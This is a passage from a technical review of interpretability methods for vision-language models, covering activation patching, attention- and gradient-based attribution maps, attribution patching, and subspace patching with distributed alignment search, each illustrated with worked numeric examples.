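*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* offers a test of this explanation on a different task. The researchers asked three VLMs whether a picture and a prompt were safe together. In 57 pairs, the picture stayed the same and one word of the prompt changed, as in "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In 60 other pairs, the question stayed the same and part of the picture changed. If the explanation is right, patches for both kinds of pairs should work first wherever the inputs differ and later at the answer position.

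The researchers define the handoff as the first layer at which copying the answer position's state from the safe run closes, on average, more than half of the gap.

| Model | Handoff, changed word | Pairs used | Handoff, changed picture | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64 layers) | Layer 45 | 36 | Layer 44 | 25 |
| InternVL3-8B (28 layers) | Layer 19 | 32 | Layer 18 | 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B (48 layers) | Layer 26 | 26 | Layer 26 | 25 |

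Some shift to the answer position has to happen by construction, but it didn't have to come at almost the same layer for both kinds of pairs, as it did here. It was also abrupt. For changed pictures in InternVL3, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.53 in a single layer. The difference between the inputs determines where early patches work, but it hardly affects the layer at which patching the answer position starts to work.

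By then, the answer position seems to represent a verdict more than the particular evidence behind it. The researchers averaged the safe-minus-unsafe difference over the other pairs in the set and added it to the state of a held-out pair. Adding this average moved the model's verdict at roughly the same layers as copying the matching state did. A linear readout of these late states also predicted the model's verdict better than it predicted the correct label, so the shared direction reflects the model's decision, even when that decision is wrong.

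The picture results have an important weakness, because most of the image pairs also differ outside the edited region. A patch at the answer position may therefore transfer the effect of some unintended change. Restricting the analysis to the 14 clean pairs would leave very few examples, since each model judged only 15 to 25 of the 60 pairs correctly.

The agreement with the color studies is also indirect. The safety task has two possible answers and involves no conflict between a picture and stored knowledge. The two kinds of pairs had differently worded instructions. Still, the same order of events in both kinds of pairs makes it more likely that the color studies' results reflect different stages of a similar process.

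### The route from picture to answer

In the safety study, the edited region lost its influence before the answer position gained much. In between, the relevant information was presumably elsewhere. The question tokens are an obvious candidate, but patching the most relevant word in the prompt had little effect.

Attention-blocking experiments also point to the question tokens. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tested four LLaVA models on six types of question that they usually answered correctly, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The researchers blocked chosen attention connections in windows of nine layers and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

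In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered that probability by about 60% around layers 0–4. A further drop near layer 10 was about 21% in four of the six question types. The first drop came mostly from patches that did not show the objects in question, and the second mostly from patches that did. Blocking the answer position from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to 30%, mainly in the middle layers, while blocking it from attending to the image usually had little effect.

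Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that information about the whole image moves into the question tokens first, followed by information about the relevant objects, and that the result then moves to the answer position. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports a similar route in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B for questions about videos with sound. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the video and audio caused large drops, while blocking the answer position from attending to them changed almost nothing.

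This account conflicts with the color-patching results in the same model. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched LLaVA-1.5-13B shortly before its average crossover at layer 20.6. Patching only the image tokens flipped as many answers as patching every position, and patching only the text tokens flipped none. On Zhang and colleagues' account, the question tokens should already have had most of the information they needed by then.

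The task may explain the difference. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions listed the possible answers or were about relations between objects, which gave the question tokens more to combine with the image. The color questions require only one property. In earlier experiments, Neo and colleagues and Salazar and colleagues also found information reaching the answer position directly from the image. The form of the answer could matter too, because if the color is not the first word, the model can use the image again while it writes.

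Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the answer position. The probability of the answer's lowercase form rose in the middle layers, then fell almost to zero as the capitalized form replaced it. They interpret this as the model settling the meaning before the spelling.

### Recalling a fact about what the picture shows

Some questions require the model to recognize something and then recall a fact about it. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to locate this recall. For example, they showed the model a picture of Seattle's Space Needle and asked which city "this building" was in. In the second run, they kept the picture but replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needed the image. They then restored states from the original run in the second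 run.

Restoring MLP outputs in layers 1–4 recovered the answer in LLaVA-7B, whereas the effective layers in its text-only base model were 4–7. Basu and colleagues conclude that VLMs retrieve facts from earlier layers than text-only models do. They also found that attention in layers 16–17 was most active in moving information to the end of the question.

Their comparison allows a simpler interpretation. The picture of the Space Needle was present in both runs, and only the words referring to it changed. Restoring an early state at those words may make the model use the picture again, after which later layers can identify the building and recall its city. In the text-only model, the changed words were the building's name. The difference between layers 1–4 and 4–7 could therefore come from replacing a reference to the picture in one model and a name in the other.

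To support the location they had identified, Basu and colleagues changed the weights of an early MLP layer to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 for reworded questions, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 points. Edits to early layers also worked better than edits to later ones. This makes the early layers a good place to insert an answer, but it does not establish that the model normally stores the fact there.

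*Too Late to Recall* (2025) later compared 14 VLMs with the language models they were built from and found that 11 of the VLMs were worse at recalling facts. Patching and other tests in five of the VLMs suggested that the weaker ones identify the person or object in the picture too late to use the language model's existing recall mechanism. Copying in the language model's representation of the entity improved their answers, as did prompting them to reason step by step.

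### The same task as text and as an image

A similar delay appears in tasks that do not depend on stored facts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three VLMs matched image and text versions of five tasks. In one, the model counted bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The models were usually more accurate with text. On arithmetic, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 99.2% with text and 67.6% with images.

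For each version, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task largely on its own. They scored components with a gradient-based approximation of patching and kept just enough of them to preserve over 80% of the model's performance, measured by logit differences. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the positions holding the picture or list, 12% at the question and 38% at the answer position.

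These scores probably understate how much the circuits share, because circuits of different sizes cannot overlap completely. The text circuits contained 7% of the model's components on average and the image circuits 15%. Even if a text circuit of average size lay entirely inside an image circuit of average size, the two would share only 47% of their combined components.

Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions. Performance hardly dropped when they swapped the part at the question or answer position, but swapping the part that processed the picture or list worked no better than using random components. Different heads and neurons can therefore do much the same job once the model has processed its input. A researcher who patches only text runs could find a working circuit and still name the wrong components for the same question about a picture.

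The visual tokens' states became more similar to the matching text in later layers, but by then the question tokens had already taken information from them. To make these later states available sooner, Nikankin and colleagues copied them back into earlier layers and ran the model from there. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, counting improved most when they copied states from around layer 36 to around layer 5.

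Across the models and tasks, this raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. It also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. The researchers tried hundreds of layer combinations and reported the best, so some of the improvement may be due to selection.

Copying states back also gives the visual tokens extra processing, which could help on its own. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues did the same with the text versions, and the gains were smaller in roughly 79% of cases. That supports their explanation that the later visual states help because they resemble text. The exceptions were mostly in factual recall, where copying states back barely helped Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3, and the text control often did better. The researchers suggest that identifying a person or landmark may also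 require more processing at the question tokens, which this intervention does not provide.

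## Attribution from attention and gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every state it tests. Attention weights take much less compute because a single run produces all of them, and a heatmap can show the answer position's weights over the visual tokens. Gradients take only a little more compute. Researchers combine the two to score every image patch or every component almost at once, but these scores are approximations, and some are poor.

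### Why attention weights are a poor measure of influence

An attention head projects each token's state into a value vector and adds these vectors to its output in proportion to their attention weights. A token's effect on the answer therefore also depends on what its value vector contains. Suppose a head at the answer position gives a weight of 0.7 to a background patch and 0.2 to a strawberry patch. Each unit of weight on the background adds 0.1 to the logit difference, "blue" minus "red", and each unit on the strawberry adds 10. The background then contributes 0.07 and the strawberry 2, but a heatmap of the weights would show the background as more important.

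Attention is also harder to interpret in deeper layers, because earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens. A head in layer 20 that attends to patch 300 may be picking up information that came from patch 299.

Some visual tokens also attract attention even though they are unrelated to the question. *See What You Are Told* (2025) separates highly attended visual tokens that relate to the current text token from those that don't. The unrelated ones have extremely large values in a few coordinates. The same coordinates are large in the beginning-of-text token, a well-known "attention sink" in language models. These visual tokens therefore seem to attract attention because of their own states, whatever the text token is. In a model like LLaVA, where the question cannot change the visual tokens, the same patches should have these large values for every question about a picture.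 Comparing heatmaps for two unrelated questions is therefore an easy way to spot them.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

The most widely adapted remedy comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For each layer, they compute

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here A is a head's matrix of attention weights, with one row for each attending token. ∇A is the gradient of the chosen answer's score with respect to each weight, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative products to zero. In the example above, the gradients are 0.1 and 10, so the products, 0.07 and 2, equal the actual contributions.

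A second matrix, R, tracks how much each token has drawn from each input token. It starts as the identity matrix, because at first every token contains only itself. Each self-attention layer then updates it:

R ← R + Ā · R

The first R stands for the residual path, which keeps what a token already had. The product adds what attention brings in, including what the attended tokens received in earlier layers. After the last layer, the answer position's row of R is the relevance map.

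This example uses an invented model with two layers, one head per layer and three tokens: a strawberry patch, a neighboring patch and the answer position. The table lists the rows with nonzero products. The three numbers in each cell refer to the three tokens in that order.

| Layer and attending token | Attention | Gradient | Product, without negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neighboring patch | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
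| Layer 1, answer position | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 1, −0.5, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 2, answer position | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0 |

After layer 1, the neighboring patch's row of R is (0.3, 1, 0) and the answer position's row is (0.1, 0, 1). In layer 2, the answer position adds 0.2 times the strawberry patch's row, (1, 0, 0), and 0.4 times the neighboring patch's row. These additions sum to (0.32, 0.4, 0), so the answer position's final row is (0.42, 0.4, 1).

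The strawberry patch's 0.42 consists of 0.1 taken directly in layer 1, 0.2 taken directly in layer 2, and 0.12 that came through the neighboring patch. Averaging raw attention over the two layers would give the strawberry 0.15 and its neighbor 0.60.

#### Dropped negatives and the size of the gradient

In layer 1, the answer position's attention to the neighboring patch counted against the answer, with a product of −0.35. The rule discards this negative product, which raises the neighbor's final score from 0.05 to 0.40. The rule also discards negative products before averaging across heads, so if one head's product is +0.6 and another's is −0.6, the result is 0.3 instead of zero. When the candidate answers are "blue" and "red", a second map computed for "red" would recover some of the discarded evidence.

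The rule also depends on the scale of the score. If we multiply the score by 10, every gradient grows tenfold, and so do the direct contributions, but the two-step path through the neighboring patch grows a hundredfold. The strawberry ends with 15 and its neighbor with 4, although the model is the same.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, remove this dependence by making each row of Ā sum to 1. They also replace the fixed, equal weights on the residual and attention paths with the update R ← αR + βĀR, where α and β sum to 1 and depend on how strongly the token states before and after attention affect the answer. They report better results than earlier methods in tests that remove input tokens.

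#### Cross-attention

When text tokens read from a separate store of image vectors, the rule needs several maps. R_TT records what text tokens have drawn from text and R_II what image tokens have drawn from the image, and both start as identity matrices. R_TI records what text tokens have drawn from the image and R_IT the reverse, and both start at zero. Self-attention among the text tokens updates R_TT as before and also passes on what those tokens already know about the image:

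R_TI ← R_TI + Ā · R_TI

A cross-attention layer, in which text reads from the image, makes two updates:

R_TI ← R_TI + N(R_TT)ᵀ · Ā · N(R_II)

R_TT ← R_TT + Ā · R_IT

N subtracts the identity, scales each row to sum to 1 and adds the identity back, so a token's own content and the content it gathered through attention get equal weight. Suppose patch 1 gathered three quarters of that content from itself and one quarter from patch 2. Its row in N(R_II) is then (1.75, 0.25). Ignoring the text factor, a word with a weighted attention of 0.4 to patch 1 gives relevance 0.7 to patch 1 and 0.1 to patch 2. In models whose image vectors never take in text, R_IT stays at zero and the last update has no effect.

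#### Early tests

Chefer and colleagues tested the rule on VisualBERT, which puts image and text tokens in one sequence, and LXMERT, which uses cross-attention. They took 10,000 questions about pictures and removed input tokens in order of relevance. LXMERT kept most of its accuracy even after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, least relevant first. Accuracy never reached zero in these tests, because a model can often guess the answer from the question alone.

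They also tested an image classifier, removing the most relevant patches first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The rule scored 17.3, raw attention 24.0 and Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, 34.1. Their previous method, which is much harder to implement, scored 17.0. All the models they tested give a single label or detect objects, whereas a modern VLM is far deeper and writes its answer one token at a time.

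### Maps for models that write their answers

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, adapted the rule to such models. GLIMPSE makes a map for each generated token, which takes one backward pass per token, and then averages the maps. Tokens count for more if the model was confident in them and if they depended strongly on the prompt. Within a layer, heads count for more if their attention falls on positions with positive gradients. Apart from constant factors, the update for each layer is

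R ← R + α · E · R

E is the weighted average over heads, with each row scaled to sum to 1. The layer's weight α combines the size of its gradients with a fixed weighting toward later layers.

Using Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Shen compared the maps with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. In two further tests, deletion removed the patches that a map ranked highest, and insertion restored them to a blurred image. Both tests measured the probability the model gave to its original answer, scaled so that 0 corresponds to the blurred image and 1 to the intact one. The table gives averages over the top 30% of patches.

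| Map | Rank correlation with human attention | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Chefer rule, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer rule, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

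Attention rollout, which multiplies the raw attention matrices of successive layers without using gradients, did badly. The original Chefer rule also did badly, and was worse than raw attention on all three measures. Limiting the rule to the last 12 layers helped a great deal. Shen attributes this to noise that builds up from the early layers.

Much of GLIMPSE's success comes from its fixed preference for later layers. In Shen's setting, the last of the model's 64 layers starts with about 300,000 times the weight of the first. Without this preference, the correlation with human attention drops from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen also reports results from the settings that scored best, so results may be somewhat worse on another model or dataset.

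The human attention maps in the bottom row contain no information about the model, yet they beat GLIMPSE on both deletion and insertion. Any map that highlights the part of the picture that matters for the question can therefore score well on these tests, so a good score is weak evidence that a map reflects how this model reached its answer.

#### A layer-wise map for counting

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) use a simpler variant in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* to study why VLMs miscount objects. They add the identity matrix to each layer's gradient-weighted attention, scale every row to sum to 1, and multiply the matrices for the last few layers. The answer position's row of the product then gives each input's share of the relevance. In the three-token example, the strawberry patch gets 0.24, its neighbor 0.19 and the answer position itself 0.57.

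The sign in their published formula is puzzling. The formula takes the gradient of a cross-entropy loss, which falls as the chosen word becomes more probable, and keeps only the positive values. Those values mark attention that makes the word less probable, whereas Chefer and colleagues keep attention that makes it more probable. The code may reverse the sign, but this is worth checking before implementing the formula as written.

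The maps overlapped more with the objects when the prompt described their texture and color, but counting did not improve. For textured objects, the most detailed prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 17.2% to 9.6% and Kimi-VL's from 27.2% to 23.0%. Sengupta and colleagues did not check these maps with deletion or insertion, so the models may have found the objects but failed to count them, or the maps may not have shown what the models used.

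They also changed the attention weights directly. Doubling attention to all visual tokens in every layer cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on synthetic pictures from 33% to 7%. Doubling attention to the objects' patches and halving it for the background, only in late layers, raised accuracy to 35%. The same change lowered Kimi-VL's accuracy from 32% to 30%, so directing more attention to the objects evidently does not always improve the answer.

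### What a relevance map locates

A relevance map scores parts of the input but does not locate the computation that used them. In the worked example, the strawberry patch's score of 0.42 combined contributions from three routes through two layers, and the final map shows only their sum. The rule also follows only attention and the residual path, so it reflects the MLP sublayers only through their influence on the gradients.

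Relevance scores for visual tokens give only an approximate location in the image. The image encoder mixes information across patches, so relevance at visual token 300 does not necessarily mean that the pixels in patch 300 mattered. Extending the calculation back through the encoder would help.

One of Shen's examples shows how easily readers can infer too much from a map. Shown a men's restroom and asked which sex uses it, the model answered that both do. The map highlighted the sinks, and Shen concludes that the model focused on them instead of the urinals. But the answer mentions the urinals, so the model apparently recognized them and drew the wrong conclusion, a mistake that no heatmap over the picture could locate.

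### One name, over a hundred maps

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers produce a grid of values for each feature. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the weighted grids and drops negative values. Transformers have no single equivalent of these grids, so a researcher must choose a layer, then token states, attention weights or MLP outputs, and decide which gradients to average and how to combine attention heads.

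Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for one standard image classifier. For the same picture of a terrier, some versions produced maps that highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings and some were almost blank. The almost blank maps came from the last layer, where the classifier computes its label from a single special token and doesn't use the patches. For the same reason, a map based on LLaVA's visual tokens after the last layer would be blank.

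The researchers then examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, 54 of them on VLMs. Only 26 justified their version or clearly relied on earlier work that had defined one. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The sample covers a limited set of venues, but it is large enough to show that "we used Grad-CAM" is an inadequate description of a method. The choice of version also affects comparisons between methods, because the Grad-CAM scores that Chefer and colleagues and Shen report each come from one version, and another might do better.

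How neatly a map outlines the object is a poor basis for choosing it. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. Some popular maps of image classifiers hardly changed, which means they cannot depend on what the model has learned. This check can expose a problem that deletion tests miss, since a map that only outlines prominent objects may still score well on deletion.

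### Integrated gradients

Researchers usually want to know the effect of a large change, such as replacing a blue strawberry with a red one. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different.

A head at the answer position might divide its attention between a strawberry patch and a neutral token. If the patch's attention score before the softmax is z and the neutral token's is fixed at 0, the head's weight on the patch is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In this example, the head adds 6 times this weight to the logit difference. At z = 4, the weight is 0.98 and the head contributes 5.89. At z = 0, the weight is 0.5 and the head contributes 3, so lowering z from 4 to 0 reduces the logit difference by 2.89.

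At z = 4, the function is nearly flat, or saturated, because the weight is already close to its maximum of 1. The gradient there is only 0.11, which predicts a change of 0.42 over four units, a seventh of the true effect. At z = 0, the other end of the path, the gradient is 1.5, which predicts a change of 6, about twice the true effect.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the whole path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

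attribution of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

In the example, the gradients at z = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 average 0.724. Multiplying by 4 gives 2.90, which is almost exactly right. With enough steps, the attributions of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in the model's score.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black picture, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ and xᵢ′ are equal, so this baseline would be a poor choice for a question about a black cat. A correct total also does not guarantee a good ranking. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, the top-ranked visual tokens mattered less than the object's tokens and their neighbors together.

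### Attribution patching

The same idea can approximate activation patching. Let m(h) be the logit difference in the target run when one component's output is h and the later layers compute as usual. An exact patch measures

effect = m(h_source) − m(h_target)

If m is close to a straight line between the two outputs, its slope at h_target is enough:

estimated effect = (h_source − h_target) · ∇m(h_target)

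This is the first term of a Taylor expansion, and Nanda proposed using it as "attribution patching". If the two outputs differ by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. The Chefer product, ∇A ⊙ A, has the same form. Each entry estimates how much the score would fall if that attention weight were set to zero and the others stayed the same.

This method is faster than exact patching because one run on each of the two inputs gives both outputs of every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Exact patching would need a separate run for each activation, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla.

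Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to shortlist components and then patching the top ones exactly. This exposes inflated scores. The more serious problem is that it misses important components that score too low to make the shortlist. In text-only models with up to 12 billion parameters, they found two common causes of these low scores.

One is saturation, as in the head above, and the other is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 5 to the logit difference directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

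### Repairing the estimates

For saturated attention, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the later steps. This gives the exact answer for the invented head, because everything after its softmax is linear. Correcting all heads together takes less than two extra runs.

The repair for cancellation recomputes the estimates with one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values. When the layer that carries the −4.95 is blocked, the component's estimate rises to 5, so it no longer looks negligible. The two repairs together are called AtP*. On a factual prompt in the 12-billion-parameter model, the attention repair brought most of the improvement for attention components, while the cancellation repair raised the estimates for a few badly underrated neurons. The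 cancellation repair was less useful when estimates were averaged over many prompt pairs, since cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) takes a more general approach by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the difference between the two outputs and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. The table shows each method applied to the invented head.

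| Method | Patch from z = 0 to z = 4 | Patch from z = 4 to z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | +2.89 | −2.89 |
| Attribution patching | +6.00 | −0.42 |
| With the second term | +6.00 | −1.24 |
| Integrated gradients, four steps | +2.90 | −2.90 |
| Recomputed attention | +2.89 | −2.89 |

The second term is zero at z = 0 because the curve has no curvature there. Zhang and Wang therefore split the patch into several steps and apply both terms at each. Two steps reduce the first estimate from 6.00 to 3.30.

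The tests covered text-only models with up to 9 billion parameters. Error here means the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. On a task that requires choosing the right name in a sentence, five steps cut the error from 18.1% to 3.0% in GPT-2 and from 19.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

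Results were much worse on factual questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the error fell only from 51.7% to 40.7%, and integrated gradients with ten steps gave almost the same error, 40.6%. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. They agree with each other but still differ greatly from the exact patch, which suggests that something besides curvature is causing the remaining error. The estimates and the patches may measure different things.

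Zhang and Wang also use the second term as a warning, treating an estimate as suspicious if the term's size is more than 0.3 times that of the ordinary estimate. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. But the warning can miss a large error. For the invented head at z = 0, the ratio is 0 even though the estimate is twice the true effect.

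### Does a better estimate find a better circuit?

Researchers often use these scores to find circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit-finding methods on four text-only models. Most of the methods score edges, the connections between one component's output and a later component's input. *MIB* keeps the highest-scoring edges, replaces the rest with values from a run on a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. In the table, 0 means the circuits matched the full model at every size.

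| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

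The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over five inputs between the two prompts. Mueller and colleagues rank it first overall, based partly on a second measure that rewards circuits for performing well. On the measure in the table, its lead is small. It averages 0.068 across all eleven combinations of model and task, versus 0.075 for plain attribution patching. Without the names task in Qwen-2.5, plain attribution patching would be slightly ahead.

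Exact patching did much worse than its approximation in Qwen-2.5. The researchers could only run it on fewer examples, which may be part of the reason. It also tests each edge with all the others intact, so if two edges can compensate for each other, both get low scores and may be left out of the circuit. Attribution patching has the same weakness in principle. Zhang and Wang bring its scores closer to those of exact patching, which makes it a better substitute for single patches but doesn't necessarily improve the circuits.

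Scoring whole components instead of edges gave worse circuits in most cases, partly because the benchmark counts all outgoing edges of each included component. Scores based on replacing an edge's value with its average usually did worse than scores based on replacing it with the value from a matched prompt. The evaluation also used matched-prompt replacement.

None of these tests of attribution patching included pictures. VLMs may be harder because replacing a picture changes hundreds of visual tokens, often by a lot, and larger changes can make the linear approximation less accurate. Adding up the estimates for a group of tokens also ignores any interaction between them. Nikankin and colleagues used such estimates for their VLM circuits, though they did check how well the finished circuits performed.

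To check the low-scoring components that are not patched individually, Kramár and colleagues exactly patch random groups of them and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. This puts a statistical limit on how large an effect the shortlist could have missed. The same procedure should work for visual tokens if the effects of the tokens in a group roughly add up.

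## Patching a subspace, and the dispute over whether it creates what it finds

The state at the answer position holds more than one piece of information. After a picture of a blue strawberry, it may encode the color, the object and the kind of answer the question requires. Copying the whole state from another run replaces all of these at once, so a successful patch doesn't show which one mattered. Swapping single coordinates rarely isolates one feature, because models tend to spread a feature over many coordinates and use each coordinate for many features. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of coordinates that change when one feature changes. Subspace patching replaces only the part of a state that lies along chosen directions.

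Patching a subspace can be much more precise than patching the whole vector. Mueller and colleagues tried to change the continent that text-only models associate with a city without changing its country or language. At the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, swapping the whole vector gave the intended answer in 62% of cases, and swapping a learned subspace gave it in 85%. But being able to choose any direction also makes it easier to find one that changes the answer for the wrong reason. The dispute over this problem began with text-only models, and nearly all the evidence comes from them.

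### Patching along one direction

Let v be a direction of length 1. The dot product v · h measures how far a state h extends along it. The patch gives the target state the source state's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged:

patched state = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v

Suppose the target state is (1, 2), the source state is (4, 3) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The target's value along v is 2.2 and the source's is 4.8. The patch adds 2.6 times v to the target state, which gives (2.56, 4.08). The result has the source's value along v but equals neither original state. To patch several perpendicular directions, the researcher makes the same replacement along each.

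### How DAS learns a direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the directions by gradient descent. The researcher first writes a simple account of the task with a named variable, such as "the color in the picture". This account predicts how the answer should change if only that variable took its value from another run.

DAS then starts from random directions at a chosen layer and position. It patches along them for many pairs of inputs, measures how far the model's answers are from the predicted ones, and adjusts the directions to reduce the error. The model's weights stay fixed.

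The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy: the share of patched runs that produce the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with addition. The target run is 17 + 25, which requires carrying a one, and the source run is 30 + 47, which does not. If a patch transfers only the carry value, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Any other answer counts as a failure, so this score is stricter than a flip rate that counts every changed answer.

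DAS doesn't always succeed. It was the best method overall in Mueller and colleagues' tests, but for the carry it reached only 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. In Gemma-2 2B it reached 35%, the same as swapping the whole vector.

Researchers often narrow the search before they train a direction. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), a text-only study, uses whole-vector patching to choose the token position, then runs DAS there. It alternates between patching from literal sentences into metaphorical ones and the reverse, so the learned direction has to work both ways.

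The training signal comes only from the model's output, so DAS will accept any direction that produces the right answers, whether or not the model normally uses it.

### A direction that should not work

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong with a tiny network. It takes one number, x, and multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values. It then multiplies those values by (0, 2, 1) and adds the results:

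hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

The network copies its input x to the output through the third hidden value. The first value also equals x, but it doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second value is always 0, but changing it would change the output. Its direction is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs.

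The table shows what happens when the source input is 5 and the target input is 1.

| What the patch replaces | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second values, separately | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The single direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

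In the last row, v is (1, 1, 0) divided by √2, so its length is 1. The source state's value along v is 5/√2 and the target's is 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the target state (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5.

The patch produces the same output as swapping the true variable would, even though the third value still holds the target's 1. The patch takes the difference between the two runs from the disconnected value. Because v ties the first two values together, the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant second value, which the output then doubles. No ordinary input gives this network a second value of 2.

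In the fifth row, replacing both values does not change the answer, although the plane they span contains the direction that works. If patching a direction changes the answer but patching a larger subspace that contains it does not, the change may be due to this effect.

An optimizer would also tend to find such a direction. If v leans toward the dormant direction by an angle α, the movement along that direction is proportional to cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where v is an equal mix of the two directions.

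### The null-space test in GPT-2

Real networks have many disconnected directions, particularly inside MLP sublayers. In GPT-2 small, a text-only model, each MLP sublayer expands its input into 3,072 hidden values, then multiplies them by a matrix, the down-projection, to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Because the output has only 768 dimensions, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions make up the null space, where a change doesn't affect the sublayer's output. The remaining dimensions form the row space.

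Any direction v in the hidden values is the sum of a null-space part and a row-space part. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by discarding the disconnected null-space part, rescaling the row-space part to length 1 and patching along it alone. If the effect mostly remains, the null-space part wasn't needed. If the effect largely disappears, the null-space part was supplying the difference between the runs.

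They applied the test to the name-copying task from Zhang and Nanda's experiments, in which GPT-2 small should end a sentence with "Mary" after John's name has appeared twice. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 send the copying heads a position signal that indicates whether the repeated name, John, came first or second.

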